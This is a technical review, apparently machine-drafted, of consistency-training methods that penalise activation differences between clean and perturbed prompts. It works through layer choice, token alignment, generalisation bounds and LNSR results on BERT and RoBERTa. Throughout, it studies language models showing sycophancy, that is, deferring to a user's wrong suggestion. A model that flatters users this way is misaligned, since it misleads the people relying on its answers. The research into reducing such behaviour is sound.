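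Dividing each distance by the squared length of the reference vector would put layers on a common scale, as would cosine distance or suitable layer weights $c_\ell$. Gautam and colleagues tried different layer weights for MLPCT, which uses cosine distance. Equal weights cut their measure of sycophancy by 87%, and two schemes that favoured later layers cut it by 86%. (They call these schemes "decay", but the weights increase with depth.) Cosine distance already ignores vector length, so these results don't show whether layer weights would matter for squared error.

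### Matching the tokens

LNSR and LfU run the same text through both passes, so each token has an obvious counterpart. Adding text to the prompt breaks this correspondence, which is probably why ACT training diverged when the loss covered every token position. If "A maths expert usually answers (B)" comes before the question and the prompts are aligned at the start, the penalty compares "A" with "What". If they are aligned at the end, each question token is compared with itself, but the added sentence is compared with padding, the filler tokens that bring the shorter prompt up to length. To give mismatched tokens the same activations, a network would have to ignore which words it was reading. Restricting the loss to the shared ending removes these mismatched pairs and leaves the added sentence's activations unconstrained.

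Africa and Mani say their version of ACT covers all prompt token positions. In their emergency fund example, the extra sentence about risk comes after the question. The tokens before it therefore have identical activations in both prompts, as in a prefill attack, and add nothing to the penalty. Apart from mismatched pairs, only tokens after the extra sentence can contribute, such as the marker that closes the user's turn. If that marker is one of twenty tokens, averaging over all twenty makes the penalty a twentieth of its value at the marker alone.

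### Whether every layer should ignore the perturbation

Even when tokens match and scales are comparable, a layer may need to represent a disturbance so that a later layer can correct it. For example, a language model given "teh" has to represent the odd spelling somewhere before it can process the word as "the".

A layer-wise penalty can work against this. For example, let the input be $x = 1$ with noise $n = 0.1$. One network's first layer outputs the noisy input, $x + n$, and a multiple of the noise, $3n$. Its second layer subtracts a third of the second output from the first, which leaves exactly $x$. A second network passes the noisy input through unchanged. A third makes the same correction as the first, but its first layer outputs $n/10$ instead of $3n$, and its second layer multiplies this by ten before subtracting.

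| Network | Squared distance, layer 1 | Squared distance, layer 2 | Mean penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, reading of $3n$ | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| No correction | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correction, reading of $n/10$ | 0.0101 | 0 | 0.005 |

The network without any correction has a fifth of the first network's penalty, even though its output changes with the noise and the first network's doesn't. A penalty on the last layer alone would rank these two correctly. But the third network has the lowest penalty, so penalising every layer doesn't rule out correction. It favours corrections that use small activations, and whether training finds them probably depends on the initial weights.

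The same issue arises with prompts. A model might resist a misleading hint by recognising it as a hint, which requires representing the hint somewhere. ACT leaves some room for this because it doesn't constrain the hint's tokens, and the answer's tokens can still draw on them. It leaves less room on the question's tokens, whose activations are trained to match what the model computes without the hint.

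### How a shift passes from layer to layer

Whether one layer's penalty makes another's redundant depends on how much each layer can amplify a shift. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than $K$ times that distance. Let $s_\ell$ be the length of the shift at layer $\ell$, and let $K_\ell$ be the constant of the step from layer $\ell$ to the next. If the perturbation enters at or before layer $\ell$, the constants multiply on the way to the last layer $L$:

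$$s_L \le K_{L-1} \cdots K_{\ell+1} K_\ell \; s_\ell$$

In the two-layer network the constant is 3 and the bound is exact, so a shift of 0.2 becomes 0.6. The second squared distance is nine times the first, so the mean of the two is five times the first. As long as the second weight stays at 3, penalising both layers is the same as penalising only the first with $\lambda$ five times as large. The second term has a separate effect only if training can change the second weight, when it also pushes that weight down.

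In a deeper network, if the shift is exactly zero at an early layer, it is zero at every later one. But a small early shift doesn't guarantee a small late one, so a penalty on late layers isn't redundant. If 31 steps each had a constant of 1.5, the bound would allow the shift to grow nearly 300,000-fold. This is a worst case, and the noise that Hua and colleagues added to RoBERTa-large shrank in the lower layers. A small late shift places no bound on the early one. The first network in the table above has a squared distance of 0.10 at its first layer and zero at its second.

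Li (2026), in *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning*, uses the same bound to argue that early layers need smaller perturbations, since more layers can amplify them. Li multiplies the permitted size by a factor below one for every layer between the perturbation and the output. With a factor of 0.8, a perturbation ten layers before the output could be about a tenth as large as one at the output. Li treats the bound as a guide to how much a shift typically grows, although it gives only the maximum.

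A penalty on one layer can miss part of a perturbation that enters at several layers. LfU, for example, alters the weights of every layer, and a penalty on layer 10 can't measure the effect of the altered weights in layer 20. Added text can also act at several layers. If the activations of all tokens matched at layer 10, they would match at every later layer too. But ACT matches only the shared tokens, so the added sentence can influence them again from layer 11 onward. The answer's tokens also draw on the prompt at every layer, including layers below the one penalised. These effects are the best argument for penalising many layers of a language model.

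Evidence from Gautam and colleagues suggests that a single layer can account for most of the effect of consistency training. In Gemma-3-4B, they measured how the training shifted the residual stream at the prompt's last token. Blocking this shift at any one of the middle layers removed nearly all of its effect on the answers. They also copied a single middle-layer activation from the trained model into the original one. On questions where only the trained model had resisted the user's wrong suggestion, this recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. Penalising one well-chosen layer might therefore achieve much of what penalising every layer does, though neither intervention involved training with a single-layer penalty.

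### Experiments that vary the layers

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice questions and saved its activations. Then they ran it on versions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and overwrote the activations with the saved ones until the model began its reply. Without patching, the model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. Patching only layer 20 raised this to 65%, and patching all layers raised it to 86%. They concluded that enforcing consistency over all layers is better than enforcing it at just one.

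The 86% is about as high as patching could go. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of the unaltered questions correctly. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, it would pick the user's option 13% of the time without any hint, and so avoid it 87% of the time. Overwriting every layer more or less restores the clean run, so a result near that limit is unsurprising. The paper is inconsistent about whether the patching covered every prompt position or only the shared ending. It is more informative that patching layer 20 alone gave 16 of the 37 points. The paper reports no other single-layer result, so another layer might have done better.

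The other comparisons involve training. They differ in what the experimenters restricted, which affects what the results mean.

| Experiment | Restricted part | Result by layers | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, Gemma 2 2B | Overwritten activations | Suggestion avoided: none 49%, layer 20 65%, all 86% | About ±1 point, baseline only |
| ACT, Gemma 2 2B | Trained weights | F1: untrained 0.543, last half 0.600, all 0.612 | ±0.008 |
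| LfU, Llama-3.1-8B | Penalty | Maths: none 51.5, early 53.6, middle 53.3, late 53.6, all 54.2 | None |
| MLPCT, Gemma-3-4B | Penalty | Sycophancy: untrained 0.532, last quarter 0.108, last half 0.092, all 0.070 | None |
| AttCT, Gemma-3-4B | Penalty | Sycophancy: untrained 0.517, last quarter below 0.001, last half 0.010, all 0.005 | None |

Only the gaps in the patching experiment are clearly larger than any plausible error. Irpan and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the patched figures, but if they used as many questions as for the baseline, the margin of error would be about one point, compared with gaps of 16 and 21 points.

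The ACT comparison is closer, but it varies which weights are trained, not which layers are penalised. Irpan and colleagues updated only the weights in the second half of the network. The activations of the first half therefore couldn't change, so any penalty there was a constant with no gradient, and the second half had to undo whatever shift reached it. F1 is the harmonic mean of how often the model avoids the suggestion and how accurately it answers ordinary questions. They describe its drop from 0.612 to 0.600 as falling outside the confidence intervals. The lower score does lie outside the higher score's interval (0.604–0.620), but that interval overlaps with the lower score's own (0.592–0.608).

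Overlapping intervals alone don't rule out a difference. If the two errors were independent, the gap would be about two standard errors, which is borderline. Among the score's components, the difference is clearer for avoidance, which rose from 60.0% to 64.0% when all layers were trained, with intervals well apart. Accuracy was 1.4 points lower, with overlapping intervals. These intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't include variation between training runs.

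Nam and colleagues also tested LfU with the penalty restricted to layers 1–11, 12–22 or 23–32. Each third gave at least two-thirds of the 2.7-point gain in maths from penalising all layers. The best third scored 0.6 points below all layers, which is weak evidence that penalising every layer is better. They report no error for these scores, which average three test sets, but on GSM8k alone, with 1,319 test problems, the standard error from chance is about 1.3 points. Training runs may also vary by more than 0.6 points. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a fiftieth of the usual strength, the maths score was 48.1, which is 3.4 points below the score with no penalty, even though such a weak penalty should have changed little.

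This experiment is also a rough check on whether late layers dominate the sum. If they did, penalising only the late third should give nearly the same results as penalising every layer. Helpfulness was the same in both cases, at 45.7, but reasoning was lower for the late third (64.3 against 65.6), as was knowledge (72.6 against 73.5). The late layers may count for more than the others, but these results don't suggest that they alone determine the outcome.

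Gautam and colleagues concluded that the circuits behind sycophancy span the whole network, because MLPCT worked best on all layers, but they suggested that AttCT's useful signal lies in late layers, because it worked best on the last quarter. Changing the layer weights in AttCT moved the sycophancy measure from 0.005 to 0.022, a difference of 0.017 that they called within noise. By that rough standard, the differences between layer choices in AttCT are negligible. In MLPCT, the gap between all layers and the last half is only slightly larger, at 0.022, while the gap between all layers and the last quarter is more convincing, at 0.038. A separate sycophancy test does favour the last quarter for AttCT, with a rate of 71.4% compared with 76.6% for all layers.

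Other researchers chose different layers for different reasons. LNSR leaves out the layers before the noise enters because the noise doesn't change their activations. The last layer was probably enough for Zhang and colleagues because the score that matters in their image discriminator is the output itself. Li perturbs one layer in the middle or later part of an image classifier, and found that perturbing several at once helped only marginally and took more computation to train. Li's method trains on the task loss under the perturbation and has no consistency penalty, so this result concerns where to perturb a network, not where to measure the effect. Li also proposes automatically choosing the layer where a perturbation changes the loss most during training.

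## What theory proves about stable activations and generalisation

Theorists have proved generalisation guarantees for networks that damp noise, but only for new data from the training distribution. A guarantee for data from another source also needs assumptions about how the data and labels change. Some ways of making activations more alike can force errors.

### Small noise and the Jacobian

When the noise is small, the consistency penalty measures the size of the network's derivatives. Let $h(x)$ be a layer's activations and $J$ its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that gives how fast each activation changes with each input coordinate. For a small disturbance $\varepsilon$,

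$$h(x+\varepsilon) - h(x) \approx J\varepsilon$$

Suppose the coordinates of $\varepsilon$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Squaring the shift gives terms in $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$. On average, those with $i \neq j$ are zero and those with $i = j$ equal $\sigma^2$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x+\varepsilon) - h(x)\rVert^2 \approx \sigma^2 \sum_{k,i} J_{ki}^2 = \sigma^2 \lVert J \rVert_F^2$$

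Here $\lVert J \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$. In the earlier network with $h_1 = 2x$ and $h_2 = 3h_1$, the derivatives with respect to the input are 2 and 6. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula gives 0.04 and 0.36, the same squared distances as before. The formula is exact for linear layers, and for other layers its error shrinks with $\sigma^4$.

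LNSR with small noise therefore penalises Jacobians with little extra compute. A Jacobian between two layers of 4,096 coordinates has almost 17 million entries, but estimating its Frobenius norm takes only one extra pass with random noise.

The formula averages over directions, which can hide a sensitive one. Suppose a layer has 1,000 input coordinates and multiplies one by 10 and the rest by 0.1. A random disturbance of length 1 typically moves its output by about 0.33, while a disturbance of the same length along the sensitive coordinate moves it by 10. Stability under random noise is therefore weak evidence of stability under a deliberately chosen disturbance.

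Bishop's 1995 result concerns the older technique of training on noisy inputs with the original labels. For a network with a single output $f$ and label $y$, the same kind of expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) - y\big)^2 \approx \big(f(x)-y\big)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\big(f(x)-y\big)\nabla^2 f$$

The last term involves the second derivatives of $f$ and can be negative, a drawback that Hua and colleagues pointed out. Bishop showed that with enough data this term averages to about zero near the minimum, where $f(x)$ matches the average label for $x$. Training with noise then amounts to penalising the gradient of the output. This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a standard way to favour smooth solutions. A consistency penalty keeps only the gradient term and extends it to hidden layers.

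### How noise stability allows compression

None of this shows that a smoother network makes fewer mistakes on new data. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) links the two through compression. A network with far more parameters than training examples can memorise them, so fitting them is weak evidence that it will do well on new data. But if a much smaller network gives nearly the same outputs on those examples, the fit is unlikely to be luck, because there are few small networks.

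If the compressed network $g$ has $q$ parameters with $r$ possible values each, there are $r^q$ such networks. With $m$ training examples, the theorem is

$$L_0(g) \le \hat L_\gamma(f) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q \log r}{m}}\right)$$

$L_0(g)$ is the compressed network's error rate on new data. $\hat L_\gamma(f)$ is the share of training examples on which the original network's score for the right answer doesn't exceed every other score by more than the margin $\gamma$. Compression must not change any score by more than $\gamma$ on the training set. With 50,000 examples and 16 possible values per parameter, the square root is about 0.24 for 1,000 parameters and 7.4 for a million. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for a million parameters.

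Noise stability determines how far a layer can be compressed. To compress a weight matrix, Arora and colleagues draw random matrices with entries of +1 and −1 before looking at the training data. They store each random matrix's overlap with the weight matrix as a single number, then use these numbers to rebuild an approximate weight matrix. Storing fewer numbers gives a larger error, which affects the layer's output much as Gaussian noise would. If later layers damp this noise, fewer numbers are enough.

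The proof uses four quantities, all measured on the training set. Let $x^i$ be the vector at layer $i$ before the activation function $\phi$, which here is the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Let $A^i$ be the layer's weight matrix. The layer cushion $\mu_i$ is the largest number for which every training example satisfies

$$\mu_i \,\lVert A^i\rVert_F \,\lVert \phi(x^{i-1})\rVert \le \lVert A^i \phi(x^{i-1})\rVert$$

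A large cushion means that the matrix amplifies real activations more than it amplifies random noise. For example, a matrix might multiply the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.1. Its cushion is almost 1 for the input (1, 0), so it is stable for that input, but only about 0.03 for (0, 1), for which it is very unstable.

The interlayer cushion applies this comparison to the Jacobian between two layers, so it covers noise that passes through several layers. The bound uses the smallest interlayer cushion from layer $i$ onward, written $\mu_{i\to}$. The activation contraction $c$ is the largest factor by which ReLU shortens any vector in the network. Finally, interlayer smoothness measures how nearly linear the network's response to the noise is. A Jacobian describes only infinitesimal changes, whereas larger noise switches some ReLUs on or off. Smoothness has to be at least three times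 the number of layers, $d$, for the theorem to apply. The result for a fully connected network $f$ and its compressed version $\tilde f$ is

$$L_0(\tilde f) \le \hat L_\gamma(f) + \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{c^2 d^2 \max_x \lVert f(x)\rVert^2 \sum_i \frac{1}{\mu_i^2\mu_{i\to}^2}}{\gamma^2 m}}\right)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Doubling every layer cushion halves the second term if nothing else changes.

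A cushion compares a layer's output with the most that its weights could produce, so multiplying all those weights by 0.1 leaves the cushion unchanged. The same change would divide LNSR's absolute squared distance at that layer by 100. A lower penalty therefore doesn't always mean a better bound. The bound also applies to the compressed network, not the trained one. Extending it to the trained network would require proving that the stability properties hold for all inputs, which Arora and colleagues leave to future work.

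### Measurements on VGG-19

Arora and colleagues measured these quantities in VGG-19, an image network they trained on CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy and 92.45% validation accuracy. When they added noise to a layer's input, with 10% of the input's length, its relative effect shrank quickly in the layers above. Training greatly increased the layer cushions, especially from layer 8 upwards, where most of the parameters are. The other three quantities also had favourable values after training.

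They then used a version of the bound for convolutional networks to estimate how many parameters each layer effectively has:

| Layer | Actual parameters | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 |

The method compresses the later layers to between 1% and 3% of their size, except for layers 4 and 6, which it doesn't compress. Together the seven layers have about 4.2 million effective parameters, compared with 50,000 training images. The square root in the bound is therefore around 9 before including the ratio of output size to margin, which can't reduce it by much. So the theorem guarantees nothing about this network's error rate, although its bound is far smaller than the best earlier one, which was about $10^{15}$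 on the same scale.

The quantities may still be informative. AlexNet, an older image network, had larger layer cushions when it learned the true CIFAR-10 labels than when it memorised random ones. This is an extreme contrast between two networks, so whether such measures can rank ordinary models has to be tested separately.

### Bounds for the original network

*Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (Wei and Ma, 2019) bounds the error of the original network without compressing it, provided that its activation functions are smooth. The bound depends on the margin, the weights, and the hidden-vector lengths and interlayer Jacobians measured on the training data. It grows polynomially with depth, whereas bounds that use only the weights grow exponentially because they multiply every layer's worst-case Lipschitz constant.

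The proof must account for the fact that a network can be smooth at the training examples but steep elsewhere. It replaces the loss with one that rises to its maximum wherever a hidden vector or a Jacobian is much larger than on any training example. The replacement equals the original loss on the training set, is never below it elsewhere, and has a controlled Lipschitz constant everywhere. Standard theory then gives an upper bound on the expected replacement loss, which also applies to the original loss because the original is never higher.

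Wei and Ma also penalised the Jacobian of the margin with respect to hidden layers while training a WideResNet, another image network, on CIFAR-10. Test error fell from 10.44% to 8.25% without data augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures), and from 5.98% to 5.46% with a low learning rate. The standard recipe reached 4.43% without the penalty, and they report no result with it. The penalty recovered some of the accuracy lost by departing from the standard recipe, but the experiment does not show that it improves on that recipe.

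In a second paper, *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, Wei and Ma (2019) define an all-layer margin. It is the smallest combined disturbance of all layers that makes the network give a wrong answer. If $f_i$ is the function that layer $i$ computes and $\delta_i$ is its disturbance, then

$$h_i = f_i(h_{i-1}) + \delta_i \lVert h_{i-1}\rVert, \qquad m(x,y) = \min_{\delta} \sqrt{\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert^2} \ \text{ such that the answer is wrong}$$

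For a network that classifies all $n$ training examples correctly, the bound on its test error is roughly

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\text{mean of } \frac{1}{m(x,y)^2}}$$

with a logarithmic factor and a smaller term left out. $C_i$ measures the complexity of layer $i$, which grows with the size of its weights.

The two-layer network shows how this differs from a consistency penalty. Suppose it classifies an input as "yes" when $h_2$ is positive, and let $x = 1$. Changing the classification requires $\delta_1 = -2$ or $\delta_2 = -3$, so the all-layer margin is 2. If the weights 2 and 3 stand in for the complexities, the ratio of total complexity to margin is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. Changing the weights to 0.2 and 30, which earlier lowered the penalty without affecting the output, cuts the margin to 0.2 and raises the ratio to 151. The bound gets sixty times worse, although the network's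 real error stays the same.

The bounds and a consistency penalty can give conflicting results because the bounds mainly depend on how much a disturbance inside the network affects the output, while the penalty also counts changes in the activations that don't affect the output.

Wei and Ma based a training method on the margin. It perturbs every layer in a direction that raises the loss, then trains the network with those perturbations in place. Under the standard training recipe, CIFAR-10 validation error fell from 4.15% to 3.42% for a smaller WideResNet and from 3.82% to 3.00% for a larger one, each in a single run. The method uses the correct labels and does not compare activations between two passes. The gains therefore support making the network's answers hard to change, which is a different goal from keeping its activations stable.

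All these bounds assume that the training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. The sampling argument depends on this because it uses a network's results on a random sample to infer its results on other draws from the same source. The bounds therefore don't apply to a question-answering model trained on Wikipedia and tested on biomedical text.

### When stability carries over to shifted data

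There is a simple argument that does reach some shifted data. It has four premises:

1. Each new input is an input from the training distribution after one of the perturbations used in training.
2. The perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged.
3. It moves the activations at some layer by at most $\epsilon$.
4. The output head, meaning the rest of the network from that layer onward, is $K$-Lipschitz.

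The output then moves by at most $K\epsilon$. The gap between any two answers' scores changes by at most $\sqrt 2 K\epsilon$, so the network keeps its answer if the top score originally led the next highest by more than that. Its error rate on the shifted data is therefore at most the share of original inputs that it answers wrongly, or answers correctly with a lead of at most $\sqrt 2 K\epsilon$.

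If a model trains on prompts with a user's mistaken suggestion added, new questions with the same kind of suggestion fit the trained perturbations fairly well. The argument doesn't cover a move from Wikipedia to biomedical questions, or a new type of attack, unless that attack resembles one in training.

Small random noise should leave a prompt's correct answer unchanged, but a change of wording may not. In Africa and Mani's emergency fund example, the extra sentence about willingness to take risks arguably changes the best advice. If two prompts have different correct answers but identical activations, and the output depends only on those activations, the network must get at least one of them wrong. If this is true of a tenth of the training pairs, the error rates on the clean and altered prompts must add up to at least 10%.

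The argument also requires a limit on the maximum distance that activations move on new examples, whereas training only lowers the average squared distance on training examples. If the mean squared distance on new examples were 0.04, activations could still move by 1 or more on up to 4% of them. In a language model, $\epsilon$ must also bound the movement of every activation that the head reads, including those of the added text, which ACT leaves unconstrained.

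The Lipschitz constant $K$ is usually the weakest part of the bound. For a ReLU network, multiplying the largest stretch of each layer's weight matrix gives a valid $K$, but the product can be extremely large. Training can also lower $\epsilon$ while raising $K$. In the two-layer network, changing the weights to 0.2 and 30 cuts the first layer's shift from 0.2 to 0.02 but raises $K$ from 3 to 30, so the bound on the output shift stays at 0.6.

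If all four premises hold, the argument shows only that a model's answers, right or wrong, change little. It can explain why the model loses little accuracy under a familiar perturbation, but not why it would improve on an unfamiliar task.

### Why matching two domains can force errors

In unsupervised domain adaptation, a network learns from labelled examples in a source domain and unlabelled ones in a target domain. Many methods train it so that its activations have the same distribution in both domains, while keeping its error on the source low. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) prove that this can't work well when label frequencies differ between the domains.

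Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be the error rates on the source and target. Let $d_Y$ be the distance between the two domains' label distributions, and $d_Z$ the distance between their activation distributions. Both are square roots of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here in bits, so that its maximum is 1 and not $\ln 2$. If $d_Y \ge d_Z$, then for two-class problems

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac12\,(d_Y - d_Z)^2$$

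The proof starts from the fact that the network computes its predictions from the activations, so the predictions can't differ between domains by more than the activations do. If the label frequencies differ by more than the activations do, the predictions must have the wrong frequencies in at least one domain, so the network makes errors there.

Suppose half the source examples and 90% of the target examples belong to class 1. With perfectly matched activations, the theorem implies that the source and target error rates add up to at least 7.3%. Counting directly raises this bound to 40%, because the network predicts class 1 equally often in both domains while the true frequencies differ by 40 points. A network with no errors on the source could therefore be at most 60% accurate on the target. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the same frequencies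 but puts the limit at 20%, which appears to be a mistake.

Equal label frequencies don't guarantee success either. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −0.5, while target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes both fill the range from 0 to 1, and their distributions match exactly. But every point now has opposite labels in the two domains, so the two error rates add up to 100% for any classifier.

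Zhao and colleagues also trained a domain-matching network to transfer between three sets of handwritten or photographed digits with different label frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source kept improving. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples of overlapping domains in which ordinary training on the source alone does better than matching.

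These results don't count against consistency penalties as such, because the penalties match pairs of inputs rather than whole distributions. In the counterexample, the shift gives −0.7 and 1.3 the same activation even though their labels are 0 and 1. A consistency penalty would do that only if someone had paired these two inputs as versions of each other. When the inputs in every pair share a label, the clean and perturbed sets have the same label frequencies, so the lower bound is zero.

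Pairwise consistency also allows the target domain to have a different mix of labels from the source domain. A network might produce the same activations for a photograph of a cat whatever its brightness. If 90% of the photographs in a darker collection show cats, 90% of the activations will be those of cats. Matching the overall distribution of activations to that of a collection that is half cats would force some cat photographs to have activations like those of other subjects.

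### The feature and its relation to the label

Stable activations are useful only if they mean the same thing in the new domain. Arjovsky and colleagues state this as a condition on a representation $\Phi$, a function that turns the input into features. For every feature value $h$ that occurs in two environments $e$ and $e'$, the average label must be the same:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

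The condition restricts the relation between feature and label, and the feature itself may become more or less common.

In one of their examples, $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise with variance 1. $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ each have variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ is always $X_1$ itself. The best prediction from $X_2$ is $0.95X_2$ in the first environment and $0.98X_2$ in the second, but would be only $0.17X_2$ if both variances fell to 0.1. Matching feature distributions across environments would reject $X_1$, the reliable feature, because its variance changes. Choosing features for noise stability wouldn't favour $X_1$ either, since noise of a given size changes the two predictions by almost the same amount in the training environments.

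Arjovsky's thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, turns the condition into a guarantee. Suppose the distribution of labels for a given feature value differs by at most $\delta_{\text{INV}}$ between any two environments, in total variation distance. Suppose too that the average training loss is at most $\delta_{\text{ERR}}$ for every feature value, and that no single loss exceeds $C$. Then the loss in any of these environments is at most

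$$\delta_{\text{ERR}} + C\,\delta_{\text{INV}}$$

With $C = 1$, a training loss of 0.05 and a difference of 0.02, the limit is 0.07. The formula doesn't include how far the activations move under a perturbation. The condition also has to hold in the test environments, which nobody can check from the training data alone.

A consistency penalty can help meet this condition if its perturbations change the spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a classifier that identifies cows by their green pastures and fails on pictures of cows on beaches. Adding noise to the pixels leaves the pasture green, so the classifier can be stable under noise and still rely on the pasture. If training instead pairs each cow in a pasture with the same cow on a beach and makes their activations identical, the layers above can't use the background to tell the two images apart. ACT applies this idea to misleading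 text in prompts.

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, prove that predicting from an invariant feature minimises the worst-case error under what they call the controllability condition. For every environment, the possible test environments must include a modified version in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label. In their example, a dog photographed on grass could also be photographed in front of a studio screen. If every picture the classifier is given shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background remains informative, and a classifier that ignores it loses accuracy.

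## Training experiments with random noise, dropout and altered inputs

Adding random noise to a picture of a cow leaves the pasture green, so a model can still use the pasture to recognise the cow. Theory therefore gives little reason to expect a penalty based on noise to help with data from another source. Researchers have tried such penalties, along with penalties based on dropout and on generic changes to the input. Most of their experiments test on held-out data from the training source, but two test on data from a different source, one in question answering and one in biochemistry.

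### LNSR on BERT and RoBERTa

LNSR has had the most thorough trials, though on models that are now old and small. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, on four datasets of fewer than 10,000 examples each. Besides RTE, the tasks were judging whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and rating how similar two sentences are (STS-B). They added noise at the first layer and applied the penalty to every layer with equal weight. In the extended version, they added the noise to the word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and also tested RoBERTa-large, a 2019 successor to BERT.

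The table gives validation scores as means and standard deviations over 25 seeds. The "neighbour noise" variant adds noise only in directions towards nearby data points.

| Model and training | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, ordinary | 70.13 ± 1.84 | 87.57 ± 0.92 | 60.54 ± 1.49 | 89.38 ± 0.53 |
| BERT-large, LNSR | 73.31 ± 1.55 | 88.50 ± 0.56 | 63.35 ± 1.05 | 90.23 ± 0.31 |
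| BERT-large, LNSR with neighbour noise | 74.33 ± 1.78 | 87.92 ± 0.62 | 63.44 ± 1.01 | 90.32 ± 0.29 |
| RoBERTa-large, ordinary | 80.99 ± 2.96 | 88.51 ± 0.90 | 65.27 ± 1.95 | 91.29 ± 0.40 |
| RoBERTa-large, LNSR | 81.48 ± 1.49 | 88.65 ± 0.86 | 65.32 ± 1.25 | 91.96 ± 0.17 |
| RoBERTa-large, LNSR with neighbour noise | 82.92 ± 1.91 | 90.25 ± 0.85 | 65.92 ± 1.47 | 92.03 ± 0.28 |

On BERT-large, LNSR raised the mean score on all four datasets, and each gain is more than four times its standard error. (For CoLA, another table in the 2021 paper lists the ordinary score as 61.56, which would cut the gain from 2.8 points to 1.8.) The spread between seeds also fell on every dataset, but with 25 runs per method, one variance has to be about 2.3 times the other before chance is an unlikely explanation. Only the reductions on MRPC and STS-B were that large.

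The baseline may also have been needlessly unstable. Hua and colleagues used a version of the Adam optimiser without bias correction, which adjusts the size of the first training steps. They cite earlier work in which bias correction and a small learning rate made a strong baseline for stable fine-tuning, but they don't compare LNSR with that baseline. Those two changes might therefore have achieved some of the reduction in spread without LNSR.

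LNSR seems to work partly by limiting how closely the model fits its training examples. On RTE, training accuracy fell from 95.9% to 90.7% while validation accuracy rose, and CoLA showed the same pattern. On MRPC and STS-B, training scores barely moved, and the validation gains were smaller.

The case is much weaker on RoBERTa-large. Standard LNSR gained 0.5 points on RTE, 0.1 on MRPC and 0.05 on CoLA, each less than one standard error. It gained 0.7 on STS-B, but a second table in the paper lists the ordinary fine-tuning score there as 91.99 instead of 91.29, which would erase the gain. Neighbour noise looks better, with a gain of 1.7 points on MRPC. But in the paper's comparison of noise levels, the level chosen for MRPC scores 88.64, only 0.1 above ordinary fine-tuning. The standard error of a mean over 25 runs is below 0.2 here, so an unreported difference in set-up probably explains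 the gap between the two results.

Too much noise can also hurt performance. On RTE, raising the noise level from 0.10 to 0.15 lowered RoBERTa-large's score from 82.1 to 80.9, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues warn that larger values can make fine-tuning collapse on small datasets.

### LNSR on unfamiliar question-answering sets

The question-answering experiment tests out-of-distribution performance most directly. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on the six other datasets without further training. They also tested SMART, an earlier method that penalises changes in the model's output under a perturbation chosen to change that output as much as possible. The scores are mean F1 over five seeds.

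| Test set | Material | Ordinary | SMART | LNSR | LNSR, neighbour noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia (training source) | 94.26 | 94.39 | 94.43 | 94.56 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 57.63 | 58.49 | 58.79 | 58.13 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.02 | 88.10 | 88.23 | 88.26 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 61.83 | 62.31 | 61.99 | 62.42 |
| RACE | School exams | 52.48 | 53.34 | 52.95 | 52.82 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 51.86 | 53.98 | 52.90 | 53.64 |
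| BioASQ | Biomedical text | 65.58 | 65.26 | 66.40 | 67.01 |
| Mean of the six new sets | | 62.90 | 63.58 | 63.54 | 63.71 |

Both versions of LNSR beat ordinary fine-tuning on all six new sets, by 0.6 and 0.8 points on average. Scores drop by about 31 points from SQuAD to the new sets, and LNSR reduces that drop by half a point. A regulariser that made the model rely on features common to all these sources would presumably reduce it more.

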